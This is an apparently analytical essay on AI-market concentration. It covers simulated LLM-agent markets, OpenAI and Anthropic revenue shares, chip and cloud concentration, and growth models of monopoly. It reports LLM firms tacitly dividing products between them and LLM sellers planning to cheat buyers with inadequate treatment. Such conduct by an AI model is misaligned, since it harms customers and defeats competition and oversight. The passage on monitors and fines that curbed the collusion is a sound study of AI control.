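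In these runs no agent could take more than three jobs a round, or 18.75 percent of the work when all the jobs found a taker. Under that limit, H could range only from 0.10 to 0.18, the maximum occurring when five agents took three jobs each and a sixth took the last one. An H of 0.113 therefore does not show that language models compete on nearly equal terms. The results do not include an experiment with language models and no limit on capacity, which would bear on whether one agent could monopolize the market.

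Averaging shares over runs lowers H further. If one agent wins the whole market in one run and another wins it in the next, H is 1 in each run, but each agent's average share is 50 percent, which gives an H of 0.5. The average H of single runs equals the H of the average shares plus the sum of the shares' variances across runs. The typical H in a single AI-Work market could therefore lie between 0.113 and 0.18.

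Differences in ability affected shares even under the limit. In another experiment, every agent ran on GPT-5, but some had a prompt that made them assess their own skills, consider their rivals and plan ahead. Across 25 markets of 16 agents, the agents with this prompt won about 1.5 times the share of those with standard prompts. But a larger share didn't always reflect better work. GPT-OSS-120B won the most jobs in the ten-competitor market mainly by charging little, with winning bids that averaged 55 percent of the client's budget.

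### Customers that crowd onto one supplier

Language models can also concentrate a market when they act as customers. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, simulate 50 companies that each need a load moved every day for 30 days. Each company's language model reads a list of up to 20 trucking firms, with their prices, customer ratings, sizes and specialties, and names three in order of preference. The first of the three with room takes the load. If all three are full, the load is not shipped and the company incurs a delay cost. The researchers ran 226 simulations, 100 of them with simple algorithms in place of the language models, and ran most conditions five to ten times.

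On the first day, when OpenAI's model chose from the full list, the favourite firm received between 14 and 37 of the 50 first choices, depending on the run. H over first choices averaged 0.31, whereas the formula above gives 0.07 for random choices with 50 loads and 20 firms. The customers could not imitate each other, because they had no information about each other's choices, but they judged the same list in the same way. Models from Anthropic and Google also picked the same favourite when they faced the same firms.

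The favourite could not carry all this freight. The average load weighed 16 tons, so 37 loads came to nearly 600 tons. The largest firms could handle about 70 tons a day, less than 9 percent of the 800 tons that customers needed to move on an average day. By the same bound as in AI-Work, H over freight carried could not be much above 0.09, although H over first choices was more than three times as high. An analyst who looked only at completed deliveries would have missed most of the agreement among customers.

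Over the following days the crowding eased. Full firms turned loads away, which gave work to less popular firms, including some with no ratings. Firms with too much demand also raised their prices. Ezaki and colleagues tracked the top three firms' combined share of recent first choices, which fell from 79 percent on the first day to 42 percent at the end. Random choice would give 18 percent. When they made prices respond more slowly, the favourite firm lost customers more slowly but ended with about as many. Capacity limits therefore seem to have caused most of the dispersal, while prices mainly affected its speed. Customers also paid more, with the average price rising from 0.53 to 0.96 on the simulation's scale.

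Adding each firm's remaining capacity for the day to its entry in the list prevented much of the crowding. With this information, H over first choices started at 0.11, and the top three firms' final share was 29 percent, compared with 46 percent in ten runs without it. Customers' average gain per load more than doubled, largely because fewer loads went unserved.

Two other remedies had much less effect. Showing each firm's true reliability, instead of a rating estimated from reviews, made no detectable difference to concentration. Dividing the customers among the three developers' models lowered the top three's final share only from 46 to 41 percent, which could be chance. This suggests that a variety of AI developers may not produce a variety of choices, but there were only five runs, and the models all worked from the same prompt.

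List length had a large effect with two of the three models. With OpenAI's model, the top three firms' final share stayed between 26 and 31 percent when each list showed up to ten firms drawn at random, and reached 43 percent when it showed all 20. Google's model reached 51 percent, while Anthropic's stayed between 25 and 31 percent at every length. Part of the effect is arithmetic, because a firm that appears on 3 of every 20 lists can receive at most 15 percent of first choices, however popular it is.

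Ezaki and colleagues regard the first-day crowding as an upper bound, because all 50 companies used the same prompt and differed only in a stated priority, such as cost or reliability. Real companies would write their own prompts and have their own contracts. The simulated trucking firms adjusted prices by a formula and could not buy trucks, leave the market or tailor their offers to what the models tended to choose. The researchers expect that strategic firms would make the crowding worse.

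*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) studies markets for credence goods, which are services such as car repair or medical treatment where the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. Four sellers and four buyers, all running on GPT-5.1, trade for 16 rounds. Each seller posts prices, and each buyer picks a seller or stays out. One seller can serve all four buyers. Erlei and Meub ran 15 such markets in each of 16 conditions and compared the results with an earlier laboratory experiment on people.

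They report the average number of buyers per active seller (one that attracted at least one buyer in the round) rather than H. It was between 1.5 and 1.6 for people and between 2.5 and 4.0 for the language models. The highest value came from a condition in which sellers had instructions to care only about fairness, and buyers could check which treatment they received but could not recognise sellers from earlier rounds. An average of 4.0 means that in every round with a purchase, all four buyers went to the same seller, so H over that round's purchases was 1.

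This monopoly may last only one round. If a different seller undercuts the rest each time, H is 1 in every round but much lower across all rounds. The formula for job types applies here too, with rounds in place of types. With 16 rounds and a random winner among four sellers each round, H over all purchases would average 0.30. The published figures do not show whether the same seller kept winning, so the true value could be anywhere from about 0.30 to 1.

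Buyers tended to choose the same sellers because they decided mainly on price and all saw the same prices. They paid little attention to whether those prices gave the seller a reason to cheat them. In the conditions where sellers were not instructed to consider buyers' interests, they planned to give the cheap, inadequate treatment to at least 87 percent of buyers with a serious problem. High concentration therefore did not indicate that the leading seller offered better service.

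Letting buyers recognise sellers from earlier rounds reduced the crowding in seven of the eight pairs of conditions that differ only in this respect, possibly because buyers could then base their choices on different past experiences. Erlei and Meub do not test this explanation. It is unclear how far the results extend beyond four copies of one model. The comparison with people is also imperfect, because human sellers who attracted no buyers received a small payment, while AI sellers in the same position received nothing.

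The freight and credence-goods experiments suggest that shared judgement among AI customers creates the concentration and that capacity limits reduce it, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to prove this. A cleaner test would add a capacity limit to the credence-goods market and change nothing else.

### Two firms that divide the products between them

Concentration can also be high in every product but moderate overall. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) builds on a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which two language models ran rival firms that made the same two products. In every round, each firm decided how much of each product to make, and a product's price fell as its total output rose. Each firm had a cost advantage over its rival in a different product, and the two could not send each other messages. They soon specialised,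 and often settled at about 80 units of a product from one firm and about 5 from the other.

An 80/5 split gives an H of 0.89 within that product. Some concentration is normal, because the firm with lower production costs sells more even under ordinary competition. But with the demand and costs that Lin and colleagues used, the competitive equilibrium (the point where neither firm gains by changing its output alone) gives shares of 64 and 36 percent and an H of 0.54, well below 0.89. If the pattern for the second product mirrors the first, each firm makes half of the total output, and H over that total is 0.50.

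The total understates the firms' power over prices, because each faces hardly any competition in its own product. If they have in effect agreed not to compete, there is also a case for counting them as one agent, which would make H equal to 1. It is hard to tell whether they have agreed, because two firms could arrive at the same split simply by each responding a little too strongly to its own costs.

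Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested whether rules could prevent the division. They used six pairings of models and 90 runs for each set of rules, and graded each run from 0 to 4 by how far the firms' specialisation and the H within each product exceeded the competitive equilibrium. Without rules, the average grade was 3.1, and half the runs were in the most severe category. Adding a ban on collusion to the models' prompts made no reliable difference. A system that monitored the market, issued warnings and imposed fines lowered the average to 1.8 and the share of severe runs to 5.6 percent.

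The grade combines H with specialisation, so one cannot tell from it how far H fell. Still, the agents in the comparison responded much more to penalties than to instructions. The penalties worked in a market where the firms could not disable the monitor, dispute a fine or influence whoever set the rules.

### What fixed rules leave out

Each experiment's rules limit the values of H that it can produce, often tightly. The table shows these limits for some of the markets above.

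| Market and shares | H | Lowest possible | Highest the rules allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten job-seekers, jobs won | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Seven language models, queries after Qwen3 enters | 0.24 | 0.14 | Just under 1 |
| Twenty trucking firms, first choices on day one | 0.31 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Two firms, output of one product | 0.89 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Four sellers, purchases in one round (highest condition) | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |

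The values in the second column are weak evidence of which kind of AI agent is more inclined to monopoly. The job-seekers have the lowest H largely because the experimenters limited each to three jobs. If one of them could pay for enough computing power to take all 16, the upper limit would rise from 0.18 to 1, and its reputation might then be enough to win most of them. Likewise, the trucking market dispersed because popular firms had to turn customers away. If one firm could have added trucks overnight to serve 37 of the 50 first choices, it would have had 74 percent of the loads, and H would have been at least 0.55.

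A real AI agent, or the company behind it, may be able to change such limits by spending its income on more copies or better training, buying a competitor, signing exclusive contracts, or lobbying for favorable rules. None of the simulated sellers could do these things. Agents in AI-Work could become more skilled through training, and sometimes through the jobs they did, but skill had a fixed maximum, so an early leader could not keep extending its lead. These markets therefore cannot show whether AI agents would remove the limits that kept H low. Agents in them also had no way to seize a rival's resources by force.

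Short runs can also miss slow changes in concentration. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) simulated a town of 100 LLM agents that work, shop and run businesses, and analysed 91 runs. It measured wealth inequality with the Gini coefficient and did not calculate H. The correlation between agents' wealth rankings at the start and end was 0.964 after two simulated weeks, 0.832 in four runs of 12 weeks and 0.752 in a single run of 26 weeks. A researcher who stopped after two weeks would have concluded that the ranking was fixed. In the 26-week run, the Gini coefficient also drifted towards equality, from 0.674 to 0.643. A slow drift towards monopoly would be just as easy to miss in a short run.

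The town also gives some evidence of how agents use powers they already have. Business owners could change their prices whenever they liked, yet agents did so only about 18 times in some 28,000 actions per run, and only 0.3 percent of menu items ever changed price. Regmi and colleagues found that business revenue was 4.6 times higher in the busiest tourist season than in the quietest, but wages were almost the same. The owners kept the gains without planning to, because nobody adjusted anything. Replacing the language model changed every outcome the researchers measured, so a different model might use the same powers much more actively.

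## The AI industry since 2023

Real AI companies don't operate under limits set by an experimenter, but nobody records all their transactions. The available figures cover different resources over different periods, and H is about 0.04 for some of them and exactly 1 for others. The easiest series to follow is the revenue of two developers, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude).

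### OpenAI and Anthropic by revenue

Both companies quote annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year. At the start of 2025 the figure was roughly $6 billion for OpenAI and $1 billion for Anthropic. Their shares of the combined total were therefore 6/7 and 1/7, and H was 0.735 + 0.020, or 0.76.

| Date | OpenAI ($bn) | Anthropic ($bn) | OpenAI's share | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
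| Start of 2025 | 6 | 1 | 86% | 0.76 |
| End of 2025 | 20 | 9 | 69% | 0.57 |
| July–August 2026 | 40 | 65 | 38% | 0.53 |
| End of September 2026, each firm's own method | 50 | 71 | 41% | 0.52 |
| End of September 2026, Anthropic's method for both | 70 | 71 | 50% | 0.50 |
| October–November 2026 | 50 | 81 | 38% | 0.53 |

H fell while Anthropic was catching up and rose after Anthropic took the lead, as in the earlier example of agents A and B. H must have reached 0.50, the minimum for two firms, sometime in the first half of 2026.

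NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* attributes Anthropic's figures for September and October to the company's own disclosures. OpenAI's figures are less certain. PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026) reports that its revenue passed $40 billion in August, about double the level at the end of 2025. OpenAI's chief financial officer has said publicly that it ended September with close to $50 billion. The November figure comes from unnamed people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, whose article Hindustan Times published as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

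The $70 billion figure, reported in *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), also came from unnamed sources. Nine days later, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) explained that the figure was an attempt to count OpenAI's sales the way Anthropic counts its own. If a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales.

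One can also convert in the other direction, by subtracting Anthropic's fees to sales partners from its revenue. These fees came to about a sixth of its revenue in the first half of 2026. Taking a sixth off its September figure leaves $59 billion against OpenAI's $50 billion, and H is again 0.50. This conversion is rough. *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”* (董, 2026), a Chinese account of Bloomberg's reporting, reports that investors who tried to put the two companies on one basis decided they had too little information to do it accurately.

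Luckily, H hardly depends on the answer. If one of two firms has a share s, then

H = 0.5 + 2(s − 0.5)².

The squared term is tiny near an even split, so raising OpenAI's share from 41 to 50 percent lowers H by less than 0.02. The accounting affects the size of Anthropic's lead much more than it affects H.

Annualised revenue is much higher than the revenue a company books in a year. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that Anthropic booked $4.59 billion in 2025, about half its annualised figure at the end of that year, and OpenAI booked $13 billion. Fast growth can explain the gap. If annualised revenue grows at a steady rate from a to b over a year, the company books (b − a)/ln(b/a). Growth from $1 billion to $9 billion gives $3.6 billion for Anthropic, and growth from $6 billion to $20 billion gives $11.6 billion for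 OpenAI. Both companies booked more than that, so their annualised figures for 2025 don't look inflated.

H calculated from booked revenue was 0.61 for 2025. It was 0.53 for the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), and OpenAI had $10 billion, according to an unnamed source in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Both companies grew by nearly half that quarter, so their shares barely moved. Anthropic then extended its lead in October while OpenAI stalled. Even so, if OpenAI stayed at $50 billion a year, Anthropic would need almost $900 billion a year to bring H to 0.9.

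### Adding the other developers

The revenue series shows only how OpenAI and Anthropic divide their combined revenue. Measuring the industry's concentration would also require the AI revenue of Google, Meta, xAI and Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, which is difficult to isolate. Google and Meta, for example, use models to improve search and advertising, where no customer pays for the model separately. Google also sells Claude through its cloud service, so adding up every company's sales could count some sales twice.

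If all other developers together have a share x of the revenue, OpenAI and Anthropic contribute (1 − x)² × 0.52 to H. The others add almost nothing if they are all tiny, and x² if they are a single firm. H therefore lies between 0.25 and 0.34 if x is 30 percent, and between 0.13 and 0.38 if x is 50 percent.

Suppose, using invented figures, that Google earned $30 billion from AI and four other developers earned $5 billion each. Together with $50 billion for OpenAI and $71 billion for Anthropic, this gives an H of 0.29. By the entry formula used for the simulated query market, a single developer added to a market of only OpenAI and Anthropic would raise H only if it had more than 68 percent of the enlarged total, which is over twice their combined revenue.

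Counting the frontier models that each developer releases makes the industry look much less concentrated. Akimitsu gives an H of about 0.049 for 2025 on this measure, equivalent to twenty equal developers. The measure counts each model once, regardless of how many users it has. When he groups the same releases by country, H rises from about 0.30 in 2023 to 0.55 in 2026, though the 2026 value covers only the 23 models released up to July. In 2025 Chinese organisations released 79 of 164 models and American ones 68, which gives an H of about 0.40.

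### Chips and computing power

AI chips are far more concentrated than models. One firm, presumably Nvidia, supplies about 86 percent of AI accelerators, the chips that train and run models, according to 2025 market figures that Akimitsu compiles. H is 0.74 if many tiny suppliers share the remaining 14 percent, and 0.76 if a single rival has all of it. The firm would need a share of about 95 percent for H to reach 0.9.

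Estimates of Nvidia's share and H depend on whether the total includes chips that companies design for their own use. If the total omits these chips and they make up a quarter of all accelerators, Nvidia's true share is 64.5 percent and H is between 0.42 and 0.54. Demand for alternatives to Nvidia is large. Anthropic expects to spend another $125 billion to $150 billion on capacity based on Google's chips, for delivery from 2028 to 2031, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026).

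A chip's maker doesn't usually control what the chip computes, so an index of power should also account for who owns the chips. Good figures on ownership are hard to find. Akimitsu uses cloud revenue as a stand-in, which gives an H of 0.141 and a combined share of 63 percent for the three largest providers. Cloud revenue excludes the computing power that Google, Meta or xAI keeps for its own use. It also attributes rented computers to the provider, though the customer decides what runs on them.

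Companies that rent out computing capacity also have some power over their customers, because they could refuse to renew. Hirschman's question about dependence on trading partners therefore applies to AI companies and their suppliers. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity. H for these three commitments is 0.38, slightly above the minimum of 0.33 for three suppliers. They make up less than a third of Anthropic's total commitments of about $900 billion, so H for all of them could be higher or lower.

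ASML is the only maker of the machines that print leading-edge chips, so H for that market is already one, but this does not put ASML in charge of AI. Control of an essential input lets a supplier block what others make but gives it little ability to make those things itself.

A supplier's power does not necessarily appear in prices. As Akimitsu points out, when an input's price rises, the product's cost rises in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If gallium accounted for a ten-thousandth of a chip's cost, a tenfold rise in its price would raise the chip's cost by about 0.09 percent. The supplier's power lies in the threat to stop supplying the input. China, which produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, required licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024.

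Such positions may be less permanent than they look. Akimitsu finds that refining is more concentrated than mining. H rises from 0.51 for mining to 0.81 for processing in rare earths, and from 0.12 to 0.26 in copper. He concludes that the concentration comes mostly from where companies and governments built refineries, which policy can change, rather than from where the minerals lie.

### Usage, downloads and documented relationships

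The model market looks fragmented in usage data. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, the largest provider had 19 percent of usage in July 2026, and H by provider was 0.115. Models from Chinese developers accounted for about 66 percent of usage and American ones 33 percent, so H by country was about 0.54.

OpenRouter's customers are unusual, however, because they chose a service built for switching, while many companies buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Usage shares also don't reflect price. In a snapshot by the investor Tunguz, 69.1 percent of OpenRouter's tokens (the units of text that models read and write) went through open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained weights for anyone to download and run. Closed models had the other 30.9 percent, but they would account for 82 percent of spending if they cost ten times as much per token.

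A large token share does not give the developer of an open-weight model much control. Other companies can run the model on their own machines, and the developer may receive none of the revenue and may be unable to switch the model off.

Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, measure concentration by counting relationships between organisations. They started with 36 model developers, ran Google searches for each month since November 2022, and used a language model to extract relationships such as sales, investments, partnerships and takeovers from the resulting pages. They found about 9,700 organisations in more than 13,000 documents. Their concentration index is only 0.054 for compute and hardware, equivalent to about 19 equal-sized suppliers, and 0.036 for models, equivalent to about 28.

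These values are low because a small pilot project and a $100 billion computing contract each count as one relationship. If ten suppliers have ten customers each, H over relationships is 0.10. But if one supplier's contracts are worth 100 times as much as each of the others', it has 92 percent of the revenue, and H over revenue is 0.84. Public documents also omit private deals, and Cen and colleagues acknowledge that their coverage is densest around large model developers. Their data are better suited to tracing who depends on whom than to estimating market power.

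| Resource | Holders | H |
|---|---|---|
| Documented relationships, models | Organisations | 0.036 |
| Frontier models released, 2025 | Developers | 0.049 |
| Documented relationships, compute and hardware | Organisations | 0.054 |
| OpenRouter usage, July 2026 | Developers | 0.115 |
| Cloud revenue, 2025 | Companies | 0.141 |
| Chip-design software, 2025 | Companies | 0.203 |
| Revenue, September 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic only | 0.50–0.52 |
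| OpenRouter usage, July 2026 | Countries | 0.54 |
| AI accelerators, 2025 | Companies | 0.74–0.76 |
| Leading-edge lithography machines | Companies | 1 |

Thomas (2026), in *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models*, considers four measures of a model's market share: turnover, tokens, downloads and web traffic. He argues that people deploy models in too many ways for any available data to cover the whole market in comparable units. Turnover leaves out free use, and web traffic leaves out software that calls a model directly. One download may serve a single hobbyist or a million customers. Tokens come closer to measuring use, but nobody outside a company can count the tokens it processes on its own machines.

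Competition lawyers normally define the market, calculate shares and then judge market power. Thomas argues that when shares are unavailable, these steps merge into one inquiry into how competition actually works. He also calls for more surveys. A survey could ask customers what they would do if their current model became more expensive or disappeared, and their answers would measure power more directly than any of the shares in the table.

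### Why concentration might rise

The main economic argument is about fixed costs, since a developer has to train a model only once, however many customers it serves. If training costs F and n developers each train a similar model, the industry spends nF, so a single developer could serve everyone for (n − 1)F less. Economists call this a natural monopoly. Whether only one firm survives depends on how large F is compared with the market.

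The Cournot model from the first section gives a rough answer. There, n equal firms have a profit margin of 1/(nε) before fixed costs, where ε is the price elasticity of demand. Each firm sells R/n of the industry's revenue R and so makes R/(εn²). Firms can enter until this just covers F, which gives n = √(R/(εF)) and

H = √(εF/R).

Suppose, for simplicity, that an industry has a fixed revenue of $200 billion a year and a fixed elasticity of 2. If training costs $4 billion a year, the industry can support five firms, and H is 0.2. At $25 billion it can support two, and above that only one. H therefore rises if training costs grow faster than revenue, and stays the same if both grow at the same rate.

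Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. But its revenue rose much faster, so its spending on computing fell from $2 to 55 cents per dollar of revenue. In the third quarter the figure was about 58 cents. These amounts include both training and serving customers.

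If half of Anthropic's third-quarter computing bill went on training, that was about $20 billion a year. At that quarter's rate, OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of about $108 billion a year. With an elasticity of 2, the formula leaves room for only one firm. If the industry's total revenue were twice as large, it would leave room for two. The training share is a guess, and the formula assumes identical products, but the calculation suggests that fixed costs are already high enough to affect concentration.

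By funding losses, investors can keep more firms in business than the formula allows. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and had revenue of $13 billion. If this funding ended, some developers might have to close or merge, and H could rise quickly without any change in the technology.

The economists Korinek and Vipra (2025) argue that economies of scale and scope in computing, data and talent push the market for large general-purpose models towards concentration. Akimitsu calls this the most rigorous economic work on the subject. Economies of scope arise when one system can do many kinds of work more cheaply than separate systems. A general-purpose model could remove the protection that variety gave in the simulated job market, because one expensive training run improves the model at many types of job.

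User data might reinforce a lead. A developer with more users sees more kinds of tasks and more of its model's failures, and can use this data to improve the model and attract still more users. The leader's advantage depends on whether additional data remain useful and whether rivals can buy or generate similar data.

Vertical integration could also help the largest firms. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with computing power and sell Claude to their cloud customers, but they also develop competing models. Sales through the three companies brought in 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023. Anthropic warns investors that these companies can see its pricing and might favour their own models. Amazon also holds about 9 percent of Anthropic, but that stake is too small to count the two as one agent.

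Customers may find it hard to leave an AI supplier. In a poll of 500 American executives by the automation company Zapier, 47 percent said their business would stop functioning properly if its main AI supplier shut off service the next day, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026). The question was about a sudden shutoff, not a planned switch. Anthropic's existing customers also spend about nine times as much as they did a year earlier. They may just like the product, but the more work they build around it, the more it would cost them to change supplier.

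### Why it might not

The revenue series is evidence against lasting dominance. OpenAI's share of the two companies' revenue fell from 86 percent at the start of 2025 to 41 percent by the end of September 2026. Any advantages it had from scale and user data did not stop a smaller rival from overtaking it. A monopoly could still form later, since customers who can switch suppliers quickly can also switch to the same one in large numbers.

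Open weights weaken the fixed-cost argument more directly. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any company with suitable chips can offer the model without paying for the training. Competition among these hosts then pushes the price down towards the cost of running it. A closed developer can charge much more only if its model is clearly better, so its pricing power depends heavily on how fast rivals catch up.

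Use of open models has grown quickly, at least in some places. Their share of tokens on Vercel's gateway, another service for reaching many models, rose from about 11 percent in April 2026 to 62 percent on 22 August, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). In June, about one in eight of the gateway's enterprise customers used at least one open model. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a study of about 1,500 leading open models, found that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and then widened their lead.

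Closed developers have kept growing despite this. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $65 billion in July to $81 billion in October. Cheap open models may be taking on work that nobody would have paid a closed developer to do, which would lower H over tokens without much affecting H over revenue. It is also unclear who will keep paying to train models and then give them away. If the developers of the best open models stopped doing so, closed developers would face less pressure each time they released a better model.

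Competition between closed developers has also lowered prices. The Straits Times credits OpenAI's recovery in the third quarter partly to aggressive price cuts. Customers who use several models can respond to a price cut by moving only some of their work. Tunguz notes that developers on OpenRouter can compare price and performance every day and send each request to the best option. This routing keeps H low only while different models are best at different things, or equally good. If one model were clearly the best value for everything, developers could send nearly all their requests to it.

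### Four possible markets

Gahntz (2026), an adviser at the Economic Democracy Fund and a fellow at Mozilla, organises these arguments in *Who Wins AI?* around two questions: how interchangeable AI models will become, and how much capital it will take to build a competitive one. Their possible answers give four scenarios.

| Scenario | Interchangeable models? | Capital needed | Where concentration is likely |
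|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Little | Cloud computing and chips |
| Brent Crude AI | Yes | A lot | Infrastructure, with a few very large model producers |
| Specialized Frontiers | Only for general use | Little | Cloud and chips, possibly also specialist applications |
| Big AI | No | A lot | Models as well as infrastructure |

In the Generic AI scenario, many developers can make a good model, much as many manufacturers can make a medicine once its patent expires, and the profits go to those who build applications or reach customers. In the Brent Crude AI scenario, models are as interchangeable as barrels of oil, but only companies as large as an oil major can afford to produce them.

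An overall H would be most misleading in the Specialized Frontiers scenario, where developers with private data or close ties to an industry hold a lasting lead in their own fields. H could then be high within each field but low overall, as with the job types in AI-Work.

Even in the Big AI scenario, H for models might not approach one. Gahntz expects the leading developers to earn oligopoly profits, and three equal developers would have an H of 0.33. For H to reach one, a single developer would also have to far outgrow the other leading developers. Gahntz considers Big AI the only scenario that could justify the valuations of the leading AI companies, so investors seem to expect more concentration than the current usage data show.

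Gahntz expects some part of the industry to be too concentrated in all four scenarios, and suppliers of chips and computing power to profit in all of them. Cheap, interchangeable models could lower H among developers but leave it high among the makers of the chips they all use. He recommends measures that would help in most scenarios, such as making it easier to switch cloud providers and attaching conditions to public spending on AI.

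### What the merger threshold means

American antitrust agencies treat a market as highly concentrated when H is above 0.18. Under their 2023 guidelines, they presume that a merger in such a market harms competition if it raises H by more than 0.01. They presume the same of any merger that raises H by that much and gives the combined firm over 30 percent of the market. A merger between firms with 10 and 6 percent of the market would raise H by 2 × 0.10 × 0.06, or 0.012. Merging companies can still offer evidence that their merger would do no harm.

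The agencies' threshold for a highly concentrated market, an H of 0.18, is equivalent to between five and six equal firms. The largest firm in a market at that threshold could have from about 19 to 42 percent, less than half of the share it would need to bring H to 0.9. The agencies set the threshold where they think a merger starts to threaten customers with higher prices or worse products, and a market above it will not necessarily keep concentrating. They used 0.25 from 2010 until 2023, so the change reclassified a market at 0.20 as highly concentrated even if no firm's share had grown.

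The presumption also covers only mergers. Anthropic overtook OpenAI without buying it, and a developer could reach 95 percent of the market the same way without triggering the presumption.

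## Can a leader outgrow everyone else?

An agent that grows faster than its rivals, as Anthropic did, could in principle end up with nearly all of a resource. That will happen only if it keeps growing faster, which depends on whether size itself helps an agent grow and on how easily followers can copy the leader.

### Exponential growth

If all agents' holdings grow at the same constant rate, their shares stay the same, and so does H. This is true however fast the growth is, even if everyone's holdings double every week.

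A lasting gap in growth rates, by contrast, eventually drives H towards one. Suppose two agents hold 90 and 10 percent, and the smaller one's continuous growth rate is 0.5 a year higher. The ratio of its size to its rival's then rises by a factor of e^0.5, about 1.65, each year. The agents are level when e^(0.5t) = 9, after 4.4 years, by which time H has fallen from 0.82 to 0.5. H reaches 0.9 when the new leader is 17.9 times as large as its rival, which happens when e^(0.5t) = 9 × 17.9, after 10.2 years. From then on, the rival's share falls by a factor of ten about every 4.6 years.

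Zanette's *Complex spatial organization in a simple model of resource allocation* derives the same result for any number of agents. In the model, agents turn resources into products. Each round, an allocator, such as a funding agency, hands out new resources in proportion to what each agent produced. After t rounds, an agent's share is proportional to its starting share times αᵗ, where α is its productivity. The most productive agent therefore ends up with everything, even if its starting share is tiny. The size of its advantage affects only how long this takes. If two agents start with equal shares and one is 50 percent more productive, H passes 0.9 in the eighth round. If it is 1 percent more productive, this takes about 290 rounds.

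Small changes to the rules can prevent this. Zanette also considered an allocator that divides a fixed fraction of the resources evenly. If that fraction is 10 percent and there are two agents with a productivity gap of 50 percent, the leader settles at 87 percent of the resources and H at 0.77. With a gap of 5 percent, the leader gets only 60 percent, and H is 0.52. In another version, agents sit on a ring and compete only with their two neighbours. About half survived, with equal resources, so H among 1,000 agents would end near 0.002, although every survivor had eliminated both its neighbours.

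### When larger agents grow faster

Write x for an agent's holding, and suppose that it grows according to

dx/dt = a x^(1+b),

with the same a for every agent. The proportional growth rate is then a x^b. If b is positive, larger agents grow faster, which is the case of increasing returns. If b is zero, growth is exponential, and if b is negative, agents slow down as they get larger. For any b other than zero, the solution is

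x(t)^(−b) = x(0)^(−b) − abt.

When b is positive, the right-hand side reaches zero at time 1/(ab x(0)^b), and x becomes infinite. This happens to the largest agent first, while its rivals are still finite, so its share and H both go to one in finite time. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) gives a more general result for AI capability. If capability grows at a rate at least proportional to its p-th power, with p above one, it diverges in finite time, and the paper's time limit is the one above with p = 1 + b. If p is one or less and a stays bounded, capability never diverges.

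When b is negative, shares become more equal. With b = −0.5, for example, the square root of every holding rises by the same amount each year. Holdings of 9 and 1 have square roots of 3 and 1. Once each root has grown by 10, to 13 and 11, the holdings are 169 and 121, and H has fallen from 0.82 to 0.51.

The table follows two agents with b = 1 and a = 0.1, starting from 1.0 and 0.9.

| Year | Leader | Follower | Leader's share | H |
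|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 52.6% | 0.501 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.64 | 55.0% | 0.505 |
| 8 | 5.0 | 3.21 | 60.9% | 0.524 |
| 9 | 10 | 4.74 | 67.9% | 0.564 |
| 9.9 | 100 | 8.26 | 92.4% | 0.859 |
| 9.99 | 1,000 | 8.92 | 99.1% | 0.982 |

H hardly moves for eight years, and most of its rise comes in the tenth. Anyone who waited for the index to rise before acting would have very little time left.

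No real holding becomes infinite, so how close H gets to one depends on how far the leader can grow before it meets a limit. For b = 1, if the leader starts r times as large as the follower and then grows K-fold, the ratio between them becomes 1 + K(r − 1). H reaches 0.9 when this ratio is 17.9, so the leader in the table must grow about 150-fold. With a lead of 1 percent, it would have to grow about 1,700-fold. A power shortage or a technological ceiling that stops growth earlier would leave H well short of one.

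The initial leader can't lose its place in this model because every agent has the same a. If the values of a differ and b = 1, the agent with the largest product of a and starting size wins. For example, a rival that starts 10 percent smaller than the leader but has an a 20 percent higher will overtake it. Increasing returns favor the agent with the highest initial growth rate, which may not be the largest agent.

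### What copying does to a lead

A follower can also grow by copying the leader. Suppose the leader's own growth rate exceeds the follower's by d, and copying adds c times the proportional gap between them, so a follower half the leader's size gains c. If R is the leader's size divided by the follower's, R grows at the rate

d − c(R − 1),

which is zero when R = 1 + d/c. If d is 0.4 a year and c is 0.2, the ratio settles at 3 to 1 from any starting point. The shares are then 75 and 25 percent, and H stays at 0.625 although the leader out-invents its rival every year. For H to settle at 0.9, d would have to be about 17 times c. More followers lower H further. With four followers, each a third of the leader's size, the leader has 43 percent and H is 0.27.

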